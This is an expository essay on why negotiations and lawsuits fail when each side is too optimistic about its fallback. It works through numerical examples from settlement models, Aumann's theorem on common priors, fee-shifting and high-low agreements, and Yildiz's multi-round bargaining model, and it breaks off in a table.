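# Bargaining Failure When Each Side Is Too Optimistic About What Happens Without a Deal

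## How different beliefs about the fallback can leave nothing to agree on

Bargaining failure is a breakdown in negotiation that leaves every party worse off than some deal would have. Strikes, wars and lawsuits that go to trial are the standard cases. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1995) cites a 1983 estimate that only 37 cents of every dollar the two sides spent on asbestos suits reached the plaintiffs. The parties to such disputes usually know that fighting wastes money they could share by settling. One explanation for why they fight anyway is that each side expects to win. Yildiz (2010), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, a survey of the theory, credits this idea to the economist John Hicks in 1932 and to later writers on arbitration and litigation. One of the survey's examples is Princeton University, which spent more than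 $40 million defending itself against the Robertson family before the two sides settled in 2008.

Suppose two former business partners, Ana and Ben, have 100 units to divide. If they cannot agree, they go to court, where the winner takes all 100 and each side pays 10 in costs. Court is their *fallback*, which is what each party gets without an agreement. A negotiation that ends with the fallback is an *impasse*. If both care only about their average takings and each sees a 50 per cent chance of winning, the fallback is worth 40 to each of them (half of 100, less 10). The splits from 40–60 to 60–40 then make up the *contract zone*, the set of agreements that each party likes at least as much as its own expected fallback.

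If each of them is now 70 per cent sure of winning, each values the fallback at 60. Satisfying both would take 120 units, so the contract zone is empty. This is mutual optimism, in which each party rates its own prospects higher than the other party does. If each is only 55 per cent sure, each wants at least 45, which still leaves room for a deal. The zone disappears only when the gap between their beliefs, multiplied by the stake, exceeds the joint cost of the fight.

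Ana and Ben may both understand that a trial would use up 20 units. If both knew that Ana would win, they would both prefer to give her the 100 units now, since a trial would leave her with 90 and Ben with a loss of 10. The same would hold in reverse if both knew that Ben would win. So for each possible verdict, some settlement would leave both sides better off. But no single settlement makes both expect to do better than at trial. Yildiz points out that in a one-round model like this one, going to court is therefore efficient by the parties' own beliefs. Only someone who does not share those beliefs would consider the 20 units wasted.

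### Where the difference in beliefs comes from

A party's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before it receives the evidence. Parties have a *common prior* when their priors are the same. Ana and Ben could each arrive at 70 per cent because they know different things, because they started from different priors, or because each reads the same evidence in their own favour. The reason affects what Ana should conclude when she hears that Ben disagrees.

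If the cause is private information (something relevant that only one party knows), Ben's confidence is evidence, because he may have seen a document that she has not. Econlib quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson as saying that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. The mathematician Robert Aumann gave a simple illustration. Two people who regard every possible bias of a coin as equally likely each toss it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

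A difference in priors gives Ana no such reason to change her estimate. She and Ben have read the same file, and each knows that the other has read it, but she began by believing that judges tend to favour claimants like her. Ben's estimate gives her no new information about the case. They can explain their reasoning to each other at length and still disagree.

Self-serving bias is a systematic tilt of predictions or fairness judgments towards one's own side. When it causes a disagreement, each side should conclude that someone has misread the evidence and that it could be them. Yildiz reports survey and laboratory evidence that people recognise this bias in others and plan around it, but do not recognise it in themselves. Players in a model with different priors behave in the same way, because each takes the other's belief into account without treating it as a reason to doubt their own.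 Theorists therefore often use different priors to represent bias.

Private information can also cause an impasse, even when a deal that both sides prefer to failure is always available. In *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, van Damme and Lang (2024) consider two people who must agree on which of them gets a dollar. If they fail, each gets 25 cents. Neither knows how much the other dislikes risk, but both know that each would rather flip a coin for the dollar than fail to agree. However, a procedure that always reaches agreement has to ignore how bad failure would be for each party. van Damme and Lang prove this for cases where one side's gain is the other's loss at a constant rate and every combination of private facts is possible. In these cases, a party that wants a strong fallback to count must accept some risk of impasse. Mutual optimism is a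 worse problem because there is no deal that both sides would accept.

### Why people with a common prior cannot openly disagree

The distinction between private information and the other causes is sharper than it looks, because of a theorem Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree*. Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Aumann showed that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal.

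The proof is an averaging argument. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ana puts her chance of winning at 70 per cent and that Ben puts Ana's chance at 30 per cent. Given everything that is common knowledge between them, Ana could have any of several sets of private information. Her estimate must be 70 per cent in every case, or it would not be common knowledge. The average over all the cases is therefore also 70 per cent, and this average is the probability of her winning that the shared prior gives on the common-knowledge facts alone. The same reasoning applied to Ben gives 30 per cent, which is a contradiction because one prior cannot give two different probabilities for the same event on the same facts.

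Two people can each know the other's probability and still disagree. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely situations, with the event occurring in situations 1 and 4. Ana can tell only whether she is in the pair 1–2 or the pair 3–4. Ben can tell only whether it is situation 4. In situation 1, Ana's probability is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. But Ben cannot exclude situation 3, in which Ana would not know whether his figure was 1/3 or 1. If they start talking, they reach agreement. Ben announces 1/3, which rules out situation 4. Ana repeats 1/2, which she could not do in situation 3, so Ben moves to 1/2 as well.

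Milgrom and Stokey (1982) showed a companion result about bets in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. If traders have already shared risks as well as they can, and agree on how to interpret new information, then receiving private information gives them no reason to trade. Their only remaining motive would be to win a bet, and the other side's willingness to take the bet suggests that it is a bad one. In the paper's example, the first trader wins a dollar from the second under outcome 1 and pays the second a dollar under outcome 2. Each trader sees only part of a signal that runs from 1 to 5.

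| Signal | Probability with outcome 1 | Probability with outcome 2 | First trader sees | Second trader sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the signal is 3. The first trader sees "3 or 4" and gives outcome 1 a probability of 2/3. The second sees "2 or 3" and gives outcome 2 a probability of 2/3. If both are naive, they accept the bet. More careful traders would also consider when the other would accept, starting from the ends of the table. The second trader would refuse at signal 1, so if the first trader sees "1 or 2" and the second accepts, the signal must be 2. That signal favours the second trader, so the first should refuse. By the same reasoning from the other end, the second trader should refuse on seeing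 "4 or 5". Both would therefore accept only at signal 3, where the odds are even, so two traders who dislike risk even slightly will not bet.

The converse also holds when the number of possible situations is finite. Hellman shows in *Almost Common Priors* that people then have a common prior if and only if there is no bet from which all of them expect to gain, whatever their private information. Hellman and Pintér stress in *Charges and Bets* that this result concerns people's present beliefs, not how they came to hold them. Two people can start from different priors, receive different information, and end with beliefs that a single prior could have produced.

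Whoever wins at trial, Ana and Ben together come away with 80 after costs. If they share a common prior, their average takings given the public facts must also add up to 80, so it cannot be common knowledge that they expect 120 between them. If they state their estimates openly, believe each other to be sincere and still disagree, either their priors differ or someone is making an error.

Aumann saw that this could count against common priors, since people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily about subjective probabilities". He thought it inconclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic bias. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him that people disregard information they find unpleasant. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* showed that the proof also needs more than a common prior. It must be common knowledge what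 the prior is, that both people update on it by the rules of probability, that each knows what she knows, and that they update only on truths. If any one of these conditions is weakened, two people who share a prior and in fact reason correctly can still openly disagree. Few litigants could claim common knowledge of all this, so open disagreement in real life is weaker evidence of different priors than the theorem alone suggests.

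### The dispute over common priors

Most of game theory assumes a common prior. The economist John Harsanyi defended this assumption on philosophical grounds, arguing that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. A more practical defence relies on classical results about learning, according to which two people who see enough of the same informative signals end up agreeing even if they began far apart, provided neither ruled out the truth at the start.

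Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, object that different priors put virtually no limits on how different people's beliefs relate, so a modeller could use them to explain anything. Hellman answers by measuring how far a set of beliefs is from having a common prior. If the distance is δ, two people's commonly known probabilities for an event can differ by at most δ. In the example of Ana and Ben, where a fight uses up 20 of the 100 units, the contract zone can be empty only if their probabilities differ by more than 0.2, so slightly different priors are not enough. This restriction still allows for the impasses people actually observe.

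Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, gives another argument against different priors, based on where people think their priors came from. Two astronomers might share all their data and still disagree about whether the universe is finite. To be consistent, each must believe that his own prior would have favoured a smaller universe only in circumstances where a smaller universe was more likely, and that the other's prior carries no information beyond his own. These beliefs are hard to reconcile with any ordinary account of how people acquire their leanings. If optimism were genetic, for instance, siblings would have the same chance of inheriting the optimistic gene, and nobody would inherit it *because* optimism was justified. A litigant who attributes her confidence to temperament therefore has no good reason to keep it.

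The case against common priors starts with Yildiz's observation that a fallback usually depends on a one-time event, such as how a particular judge rules or how a particular public reacts. In his example, Ehud Barak and Yasser Arafat could have disagreed about how a terrorist attack would change American feeling about Middle East policy, and they had no repeated trials to settle the question. Past cases help only if they are similar, and similarity is a matter of judgment. A party may know exactly how often a judge sides with defendants and still think that this plaintiff is special, and can always list enough special features that few past cases seem comparable.

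Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that people have personal tastes but not that they have personal probabilities, when the standard theory of choice derives both. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, doubts that the common prior assumption has a clear meaning, since on one reading of the models there was never a stage before the parties had their information. The equivalence with bets partly answers Gul's doubt, because it allows a test for a common prior using only present beliefs.

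The appeal to learning has a more technical weakness. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study two people who watch the same endless series of signals, each either *a* or *b*, to learn whether the world is in state A or state B. In the standard model, each person is certain how often *a* appears in each state, so both can infer the state from the long-run frequency. Suppose instead that each is almost certain but gives every frequency some tiny probability in both states. Each still expects to learn the truth. But their long-run beliefs now depend on how probable they thought the observed frequency was under A relative to B, and these ratios can differ greatly between two people whose overall views of the signals are nearly identical. For every standard model, Acemoglu and colleagues construct arbitrarily small doubts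 of this kind that leave both people nearly certain that they will always disagree substantially.

How much this matters for bargaining is less clear. In their main example, agreement in beliefs breaks down when the probability of surprising frequencies falls off slowly, but survives when it falls off fast, as in the normal distribution. They also show that when the doubts are small, the two people's beliefs come close together and stay close for a long time before drifting apart. Negotiators never see an endless series of signals. Their priors more likely stay apart because there are few comparable cases to learn from, so Yildiz's argument about one-off events is more relevant here than the long-run mathematics. Hanson's challenge still applies to what people ought to believe. But explaining impasse only requires knowing what they do believe, and parties on their way to court may never ask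 where their confidence came from.

### Predicting the fallback and judging what is fair

Different beliefs about what is fair can block a deal even when both sides agree about what will happen without one. In the earlier case, Ana and Ben both put their chances at 50 per cent, so any split between 40–60 and 60–40 beats a trial. Suppose Ana thinks that she did most of the work in the business and that 65 units is her fair share, and Ben thinks the same about himself. If neither will take less than what seems fair, their demands add up to 130 units, and they go to court expecting 40 each despite the wide contract zone.

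Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, ran a bargaining experiment in which failure to settle led to a strike that cost both sides money. Negotiators' judgments of a fair outcome favored their own side, and the size of this bias strongly predicted how long the strike lasted. Gächter and Riedl tracked negotiators' sense of entitlement, or "moral property right", through a whole negotiation and found that it influenced opening offers, concessions and disagreements independently of their legal rights. Negotiators probably feel entitled to more partly because they overestimate their own contributions. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* treats this separately from optimism about winning in court, and cites the finding that spouses overestimate their own share of chores such as making breakfast and shopping for groceries.

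Aumann's theorem does not apply to a dispute about what share is fair, because a fair share is not an event with a probability. A trial does not settle such a dispute as it settles a forecast, since a plaintiff who loses learns that her prediction was wrong but can still think the judge was unjust. In practice, bias about fairness is hard to separate from bias in forecasting, because someone who thinks her claim is just will tend to expect a judge to agree. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, a review of experiments and field data, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) trace self-serving judgments of fairness to the selective way bargainers weigh information. A bargainer who gives too little weight to the other side's evidence is liable to get the forecast wrong as well.

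## A lawsuit that both sides expect to win

The arithmetic behind Ana and Ben's decision to go to court comes from a model of litigation that William Landes, John Gould and Richard Posner published in separate papers between 1971 and 1973. *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial* (Shavell, 1981) extended the model to different rules about who pays the lawyers.

In the model, a plaintiff demands money from a defendant. If she wins at trial, the court awards her J, and if she loses, she gets nothing. Their trial costs total C. She puts her chance of winning at p, and he puts it at q. Both care only about the average amount they gain or lose.

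A trial is worth pJ minus her own costs to the plaintiff, so she will accept no less than that. The defendant expects a trial to cost him qJ plus his own costs, so he will pay no more than that. The contract zone lies between these two figures. It is empty when the first is larger than the second, which happens when

p − q > C/J.

The left side is the *level of optimism*, the sum of the probabilities that two rivals give to their own success, minus one. The defendant gives himself a 1 − q chance of winning, so the level of optimism is p + (1 − q) − 1 = p − q. The right side is the joint cost of a trial as a share of the award.

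Suppose the award would be 100,000 and each side would pay 10,000 in costs, so the two sides can settle only if the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning exceeds the defendant's by no more than 0.20. If she puts her chance at 0.7 and he puts it at 0.4, she needs at least 60,000 to settle and he will pay at most 50,000. If she lowers her estimate to 0.55, she needs only 45,000, leaving a contract zone of 5,000. Only the gap between their estimates matters, so a plaintiff who is 90 per cent sure of winning can settle with a defendant who puts her chance at 80 per cent, even if her true chance is 30 per cent.

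Only the costs that a settlement would save count towards C. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, point out that a plaintiff whose lawyer takes a third of whatever she recovers pays that share whether she settles or wins, so settling saves her nothing in fees. In the example, only the defendant's 10,000 would then count, and a gap of more than 0.10 would be enough to close the zone.

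When the contract zone is empty, meaning that no settlement would suit both parties, the case is certain to go to trial. The model also assumes that the parties will settle whenever some settlement would suit them both. Klerman and Lee consider this second assumption much less obvious, and the rival explanation based on private information does not rely on it.

### When the loser pays both sides' costs

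In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers. Under what Shavell calls the British system, the loser pays for both. The plaintiff then expects pJ − (1 − p)C from a trial, and the defendant expects to lose q(J + C). The contract zone is empty when

p − q > C/(J + C).

In the example, making the loser pay both sides' costs lowers the threshold from 0.20 to 20,000/120,000, or about 0.167. Suppose the plaintiff puts her chance of winning at 0.58 and the defendant puts it at 0.40. When each side pays its own costs, she needs at least 48,000 and he will pay up to 50,000, so they can settle. When the loser pays, she needs at least 49,600 and he will pay only up to 48,000, so they can't settle.

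The rule makes trials more likely because it adds the legal costs to what the winner gains. Each side thinks the other will probably have to pay those costs, so each expects to save less by settling. In this case, the amounts they each expect to pay add up to 16,400, although the lawyers will charge 20,000.

Shavell shows that the effect can reverse if the parties also disagree about the size of the award. Suppose the plaintiff thinks she is less likely to win than the defendant thinks she is, but expects a much larger award if she wins. The legal costs that each side expects to pay then add up to more than the full bill, which gives them a stronger reason to settle.

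Fee-shifting also changes who sues. If both sides' legal costs are equal, making the loser pay them all makes suing less attractive to a plaintiff who thinks she has less than an even chance of winning. If most people hurt in car accidents have weak claims, Shavell expects the rule to reduce the total number of trials, even though each remaining suit is more likely to go to trial. For accidents caused by unusually dangerous activities, where plaintiffs can win without proving fault, he expects more suits and, more tentatively, more trials.

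### How risk aversion helps settlement

People who dislike risk will give something up to avoid a trial. In Shavell's example, a plaintiff with savings of 5,000 sues for 10,000. A trial would cost her 1,000 and the defendant 1,500. She puts her chance of winning at 76 per cent, which makes a trial worth 6,600 to her on average, while the defendant puts it at 50 per cent and will pay no more than 6,500 to settle. If both cared only about averages, they would go to trial. But if she values her wealth by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the last, she would rather settle for 6,400, which the defendant would be willing to pay.

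Making the loser pay widens the gap between winning and losing from J to J + C. This makes a trial more attractive to optimists but also riskier, so the rule could reduce the share of suits that reach trial if the parties are cautious enough.

Risk aversion also makes it hard to infer beliefs from behaviour. Dickinson explains in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes* that an unbiased bargainer who dislikes risk may accept the same minimum as a pessimist who does not mind it. A researcher who sees only offers and settlements cannot tell the two apart.

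### All-or-nothing rulings and scaled awards

The effect of optimism also depends on how much freedom the judge has. *The Role of Judicial Discretion in Dispute Settlement* (Andreoni and Madoff, 2007) cites research suggesting that 40 per cent of disputed wills in one American county needed a court to resolve them, compared with fewer than 8 per cent of other civil suits. An American judge can only uphold or reject a disputed will, whereas a judge or jury in an injury case has wide discretion over the amount awarded.

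Suppose the judge will rate the strength of the plaintiff's case on a scale from 0 to 1. Under a winner-take-all rule, the plaintiff gets the whole award if the rating is above one half and nothing otherwise. Under a scaled rule, she gets a share of the award equal to the rating. An unbiased observer would consider every rating equally likely. But the plaintiff thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the rating will fall in the upper half of the scale, and the defendant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will fall in the lower half. Within each half, both consider every rating equally likely.

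Under winner-take-all, the plaintiff expects to get 60 per cent of the stake and the defendant expects her to get 40 per cent, so they can settle only if a trial would cost them at least 20 per cent of the stake in total. Under the scaled rule their expectations are 55 and 45 per cent, so costs of 10 per cent are enough. The plaintiff's optimism shifts some probability from the lower half of the scale to the upper half. This shift raises her expected award more under winner-take-all because crossing the middle changes the award from nothing to the whole stake, while under the scaled rule the award rises only by the distance moved along the scale.

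The argument works only if the two sides' estimates fall on opposite sides of the middle of the scale. If the plaintiff were sure of a rating of 0.9 and the defendant were sure of 0.6, they would expect the same all-or-nothing verdict but different scaled ones.

Andreoni and Madoff tested the idea on 40 pairs of students at the University of Wisconsin, who played a brother and sister disputing $400,000 of their late mother's money. Each pair had 15 minutes to settle in a computer chatroom. The students earned $3 for every $100,000 they secured, and going to court cost each of them the equivalent of $10,000. Of the 20 pairs told that the judge would divide the money fairly, 10 settled, compared with 5 of the 20 pairs told that the judge would pick a winner. The two groups were about equally overconfident beforehand.

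In this small sample, winner-take-all lowers the settlement rate by 25 percentage points, with a standard error of 15, in a regression on the rule alone. The estimate grows to between 28 and 47 points when the regression controls for how far each pair disagreed about the case. Risk aversion cannot explain the result, because an all-or-nothing ruling is the bigger gamble and should have led risk-averse pairs to settle more often.

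The model is worse at explaining why the other pairs settled. Under the scaled rule, the brothers on average expected the judge to award them $245,000, while the sisters expected the brothers to get $104,000. Joint costs were only $20,000, so the average pair had no contract zone. Half of the pairs settled anyway, and seven of those ten split the money equally. The students probably held their predictions less firmly than the model requires or found an equal split hard to refuse.

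Similar reasoning may apply to patents. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the US Supreme Court ended the practice of automatically barring an infringer from using a patented invention. This gave judges a wider choice of remedies, and Andreoni and Madoff expected more patent disputes to settle as a result. Final-offer arbitration, in which an arbitrator must choose one side's proposal, resembles winner-take-all but has different effects because the parties write the proposals themselves.

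### Why both sides can prefer a trial

As with Ana and Ben, a trial between parties with estimates of 0.7 and 0.4 is efficient by their own beliefs but wasteful to an outsider. *Private Information, Self-Serving Biases, and Optimal Settlement Mechanisms* (Seabury and Talley, 2003) gives a formula for the gain from settling under each view. The outsider's gain is the 20,000 saved in costs. The parties' perceived gain is that sum minus the value they place on the bet they would give up by settling. The plaintiff expects the verdict to bring her 70,000 and the defendant expects it to cost him 40,000, so the bet is worth 30,000 to them together and their perceived gain is minus 10,000.

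A policymaker's choice of figure should depend on how much respect the parties' beliefs deserve. Seabury and Talley leave this open, but they note that the parties' own figure may be misleading if their optimism is temporary. An outsider might still want some cases to go to trial because litigation can deter careless behaviour, which Shavell counts among its social benefits.

### Contracts that limit the stakes

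Two sides that both expect to do well at trial may still want to limit the risk. In 2004 a truck driver hit a stationary pickup. The pickup's driver, Delbert Sanders, claimed a severe back injury and demanded $1.3 million, and the defendants offered $500,000. Before the verdict, the two sides signed a "high-low" agreement, which guaranteed Sanders $300,000 and capped the payment at $1.5 million. The jury awarded him $5.25 million, so he received $1.5 million. *Trial and Settlement* (Prescott, Spier and Yoon, 2014) is the first systematic study of these agreements.

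Such a contract can appeal to both sides. Suppose the estimates are still 0.7 and 0.4 and the costs are still 10,000 each, but the award is either nothing or 1,000,000. The plaintiff will not settle for less than 690,000, and the defendant will not pay more than 410,000. They agree instead that he will pay her 700,000 if she wins and 400,000 if she loses. After costs, she expects to receive 600,000 and he expects to pay 530,000, so each expects to be 35,000 better off than with a fixed settlement of 565,000. Both would expect to do better still at an ordinary trial, but 1,000,000 would then depend on the verdict instead of 300,000.

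Prescott and colleagues derive the best gap between the high and low payments for parties whose dislike of a given gamble does not depend on their wealth. The gap is

ln[odds(p)/odds(q)] / (a + b),

where odds(p) is p/(1 − p), and a and b measure how much the plaintiff and the defendant dislike risk. If p and q are equal, the gap is zero and the parties simply settle for a fixed sum. With estimates of 0.7 and 0.4 the logarithm is about 1.25. With 0.55 and 0.4 it is about 0.61, so the best gap is roughly half as wide. The parties use such a contract only if the possible awards are much further apart than this gap and the costs of a trial are low enough.

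Optimists who did not mind risk would instead raise the stakes, although Prescott and colleagues note that such a contract might break gambling laws. One plaintiffs' lawyer complained that even an ordinary high-low agreement "reduces the whole concept of a judicial proceeding to a wager". According to the Civil Jury Project's *High Low Agreements*, most jurisdictions restrict these agreements or provide guidance on them.

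The data come from a large American insurer, which signed high-low agreements on 246 claims that closed between 2004 and early 2009. The low averaged about $44,000 and the high about $161,000. Of these claims, 99 went to trial or arbitration and the parties settled the rest. The final payment fell between the two limits in about two-thirds of those 99 cases.

As the model predicts, the parties were more likely to discuss or sign such an agreement when similar cases had low legal costs and unpredictable outcomes. But Prescott and colleagues could not observe anyone's beliefs or attitude to risk, and they do not claim to have shown why litigants sign. They note that litigants may also sign because smaller stakes give both sides less reason to spend heavily on the trial. The agreements still fit well with mutual optimism, because two cautious parties with the same beliefs could remove the risk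 and save the costs by settling outright. In *A Comprehensive Theory of Civil Settlement*, Prescott and Spier (2016) argue more generally that lawyers and scholars are wrong to treat trial and settlement as the only options, because litigants can agree on some parts of a dispute and leave others to the court.

### Which disputes reach trial

If trials happen when the parties' estimates are far enough apart, the cases that judges see may differ from the ones that settle. Priest and Klein (1984) modelled this difference in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. They placed every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's behaviour fell short of what the law requires. The plaintiff wins every case to the right of a point on this line, the legal standard, and loses the rest. Both parties know where the standard is, but each estimates their case's position with a random error.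 The errors are independent and normally distributed, and favour neither side on average.

In Klerman and Lee's example, the plaintiff's estimate puts the case exactly on the standard, and the defendant's puts it one standard deviation to the left. She thinks her chance of winning is 50 per cent, and he thinks it is 16 per cent. The gap of 0.34 is well above the 0.20 threshold in the earlier example, so they go to trial. If both estimates lay two standard deviations further left, they would be just as far apart on the line. But she would put her chance at about 2 per cent and he would put it at 0.1 per cent, so they would settle.

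The two sides therefore disagree widely about the plaintiff's chances mainly in close cases. As their errors shrink, the cases that still go to trial lie closer to the legal standard, with roughly equal numbers above and below it. The share that plaintiffs win approaches 50 per cent, whatever the law requires and whatever the mix of disputes. This holds only if both sides have the same amount at stake. When the defendant has more to lose than the plaintiff has to gain, as a doctor with a reputation to protect might, plaintiffs should win less than half of trials.

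Nobody in this model has a self-serving bias. The estimates of litigants who reach trial are too far apart because their random errors happened to point in opposite directions. By Aumann's reasoning, each side should learn from the other's estimate, which is an independent reading of the same case, but in this model both ignore it. Klerman and Lee report that the 50 per cent limit can still hold in a later model in which the parties take each other's information into account.

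Actual litigation is far from that limit. Priest and Klein saw that only 1 per cent of American cases went to trial and inferred that the other 99 per cent settled, but courts also end many suits by ruling on motions. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds, and in many other countries it is 20 per cent or lower. Nearly all studies of tried cases find a plaintiff win rate other than 50 per cent.

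The broader claim that tried cases are not a random sample has better support. In thirteenth-century England, judges stopped honouring settlements of private prosecutions and took jury verdicts in the settled cases too. Klerman found that these verdicts differed sharply from those in cases that had not settled. But *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) found that settlements in New York had nearly the same average and distribution as the damages courts awarded, after accounting for the cases that plaintiffs lost. This may mean that selection is weak, but the paper shows that suitably generalised versions of the standard models can also fit the data.

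### Trials caused by private information

Trials can also happen between parties who share a prior and make no mistakes. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, describes a model by Lucian Bebchuk in which the defendant knows how strong the case against him is and the plaintiff does not. The plaintiff makes one settlement demand, which the defendant can accept or refuse.

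Suppose half of all defendants would lose at trial with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The award is again 100,000 and each side's costs are 10,000. A defendant with a weak case will pay up to 90,000 to avoid a trial, and one with a strong case will pay up to 30,000. If the plaintiff demands 30,000, everyone pays. If she demands 90,000, half of the defendants pay and she takes the others to court, where she nets 10,000 on average. The higher demand brings in an average of 50,000, so she chooses it, and half of the cases go to trial. Both sides in each of those trials would have been better off settling for an amount between 10,000 and 30,000. But she cannot make the lower demand only of defendants with strong cases, because the others would claim to have strong cases too.

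In a related model by Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde, the plaintiff knows how badly she was hurt, and the defendant must infer it from her demand. He has to refuse high demands some of the time, or plaintiffs with minor injuries would make them too.

The two explanations predict different win rates at trial. In the numerical example, plaintiffs would win half of all cases if every case went to trial, but they win only 20 per cent of the cases that are tried. More generally, the side with better information should win more often. David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts review the files of malpractice claims, including ones that settled. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10 per cent went to trial, compared with 23 per cent of claims without one. This fits the idea that doctors know when they are at fault and settle those claims. Klerman and Lee point out that the low success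 rate of malpractice plaintiffs also fits Priest and Klein's model, because doctors have more at stake than plaintiffs do.

Joel Waldfogel's evidence is more favourable to Priest and Klein. He found that plaintiffs won close to half of their trials in kinds of case that rarely went to trial, and that their win rates varied widely in kinds that often did. But win rates alone cannot settle the question because, as Shavell proved in a later paper, a model with private information can produce any win rate, depending on the mix of cases.

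A change in the law offers a stronger test, because optimism and private information can predict different changes in the win rate. In 1975 California capped the damages that malpractice plaintiffs could receive for pain and suffering. Seabury and Talley compared jury verdicts in San Francisco before and after the cap, using other kinds of case and trials in Cook County, Illinois, as controls. Their preliminary results fitted optimism better. An earlier test by Waldfogel also favoured optimism, but he had to assume that the defendant was better informed, and the prediction he tested reverses if the plaintiff is. Seabury and Talley did not have to assume which side was better informed.

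Some trials may have little to do with either explanation. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1997) assumes that people differ in how costly they find litigation, and that individuals differ more than companies do. If so, the individuals who sue will tend to be those who find it least costly. In more than 200,000 federal suits, individual plaintiffs went to trial more often than companies and won less often. In the settlement model, these plaintiffs have a low C, so a small difference in beliefs is enough to send them to trial.

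Optimism can also combine with private information. *Playing against an Apparent Opponent* (Landeo, Nikitin and Izmalkov, 2012) models a plaintiff who knows her financial losses and a defendant who does not. Both have self-serving beliefs about what a court would add for pain and suffering, and bias on either side makes a trial more likely. Because a cap on damages can change what each side expects from the court, it may increase the number of trials when it is low compared with what the defendant expected to pay and high compared with what the plaintiff expected to receive.

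The timing of settlements is also evidence. In a model by Vasserman and Yildiz (2018), optimistic parties settle as soon as public information about the case arrives. The most direct way to rule out private information is to give both sides the same case file, ask each to predict the judge's award, and see whether the pairs whose predictions differ most are the ones that fail to settle.

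## Dividing a dollar over many rounds: Yildiz's immediate agreement theorem

In the standard model of a lawsuit, the two sides get one chance to settle before a judge decides. Most negotiators can try again the next day, so each has to consider what the other will accept tomorrow. *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) shows that in this setting, two people who are optimistic about their future bargaining power, and will stay optimistic for long enough, agree at once, even if each is certain of holding all the power.

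### The game

Suppose Ana and Ben have a dollar to divide and no court to go to. In each round, one of them, chosen by chance, proposes a split. If the other accepts, the game ends. If the other refuses, they try again in the next round, but each round of delay multiplies the dollar's value by the *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1. If they have no deal after the last round, both get nothing.

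The economists Ingolf Ståhl and Ariel Rubinstein developed the original version of this game, in which both players know in advance who will propose in each round. The players agree immediately because both can work out what waiting would bring. Yildiz lets them disagree about who will propose. Optimism about a round, y, is now the sum of the chances each player gives themselves of proposing, minus one. It is 0.5 if each sees a 75 per cent chance and 1 if each is certain. Each player knows what the other believes but does not treat it as evidence about who will propose.

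The right to propose is valuable because a refusal shrinks the dollar. Suppose δ is 0.9 and both players expect to get 50 cents if they reach the next round. Waiting is worth 45 cents to each of them now. If Ana proposes, she can offer Ben 45 cents and keep 55, since he would gain nothing by refusing. She gets all of the 10 cents that a delay would destroy. Nothing else in the game gives either player an advantage, so Ana's expected payoff is the discounted total of the gains she expects to make as proposer.

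The model assumes that chance decides who makes each offer, which is rare in real negotiations. In his survey, Yildiz notes that some economists take this assumption literally, for instance in a legislature where certain members control the agenda. Others object that power should depend on what each side can offer the other or do to it. Yildiz treats the chance of proposing as a stand-in for power from any source. A party with a 70 per cent chance of proposing gets, on average, 70 per cent of the gain from agreeing now rather than a round later.

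### When the two sides agree

Let A(t) and B(t) be the amounts that Ana and Ben expect to get at the start of round t, before the proposer is chosen at random. Yildiz calls their sum, S(t), the perceived size of the pie. S(t) can exceed 1, although there is only one dollar, because Ana and Ben may each expect to get most of it.

In round t, Ana can refuse any offer and wait, which is worth δA(t + 1) to her. Waiting is worth δB(t + 1) to Ben. A deal must give each of them at least that much, so it needs δS(t + 1) in total. If

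δS(t + 1) > 1,

one dollar is not enough. They wait, whoever proposes, and S(t) equals δS(t + 1).

If δS(t + 1) is 1 or less, they agree. When Ana proposes, she gives Ben δB(t + 1) and keeps the rest. When Ben proposes, she gets δA(t + 1). Proposing is therefore worth an extra 1 − δS(t + 1) to her, which is the amount the two of them would expect to lose by waiting. If she puts her chance of proposing at p, she expects

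A(t) = δA(t + 1) + p[1 − δS(t + 1)].

Ben's equation is the same, with his own estimate q in place of p. Since p + q is 1 + y, adding the two equations gives

S(t) = 1 + y[1 − δS(t + 1)].

The shares the two sides expect therefore add up to more than a dollar, and the excess equals the level of optimism times the gain from agreeing now. If both sides have high hopes for the next round, that gain is small, so even extreme optimism about who will propose adds little to what they expect from this round.

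### Seven rounds and eight rounds

Suppose δ is 0.9 and each player is certain of being the proposer in every round, so y is always 1. The solution starts from the last round and works back.

| Rounds left, including this one | Amount needed for a deal, δS(t + 1) | Result | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Agree | 2 |
| 2 | 1.800 | Wait | 1.800 |
| 3 | 1.620 | Wait | 1.620 |
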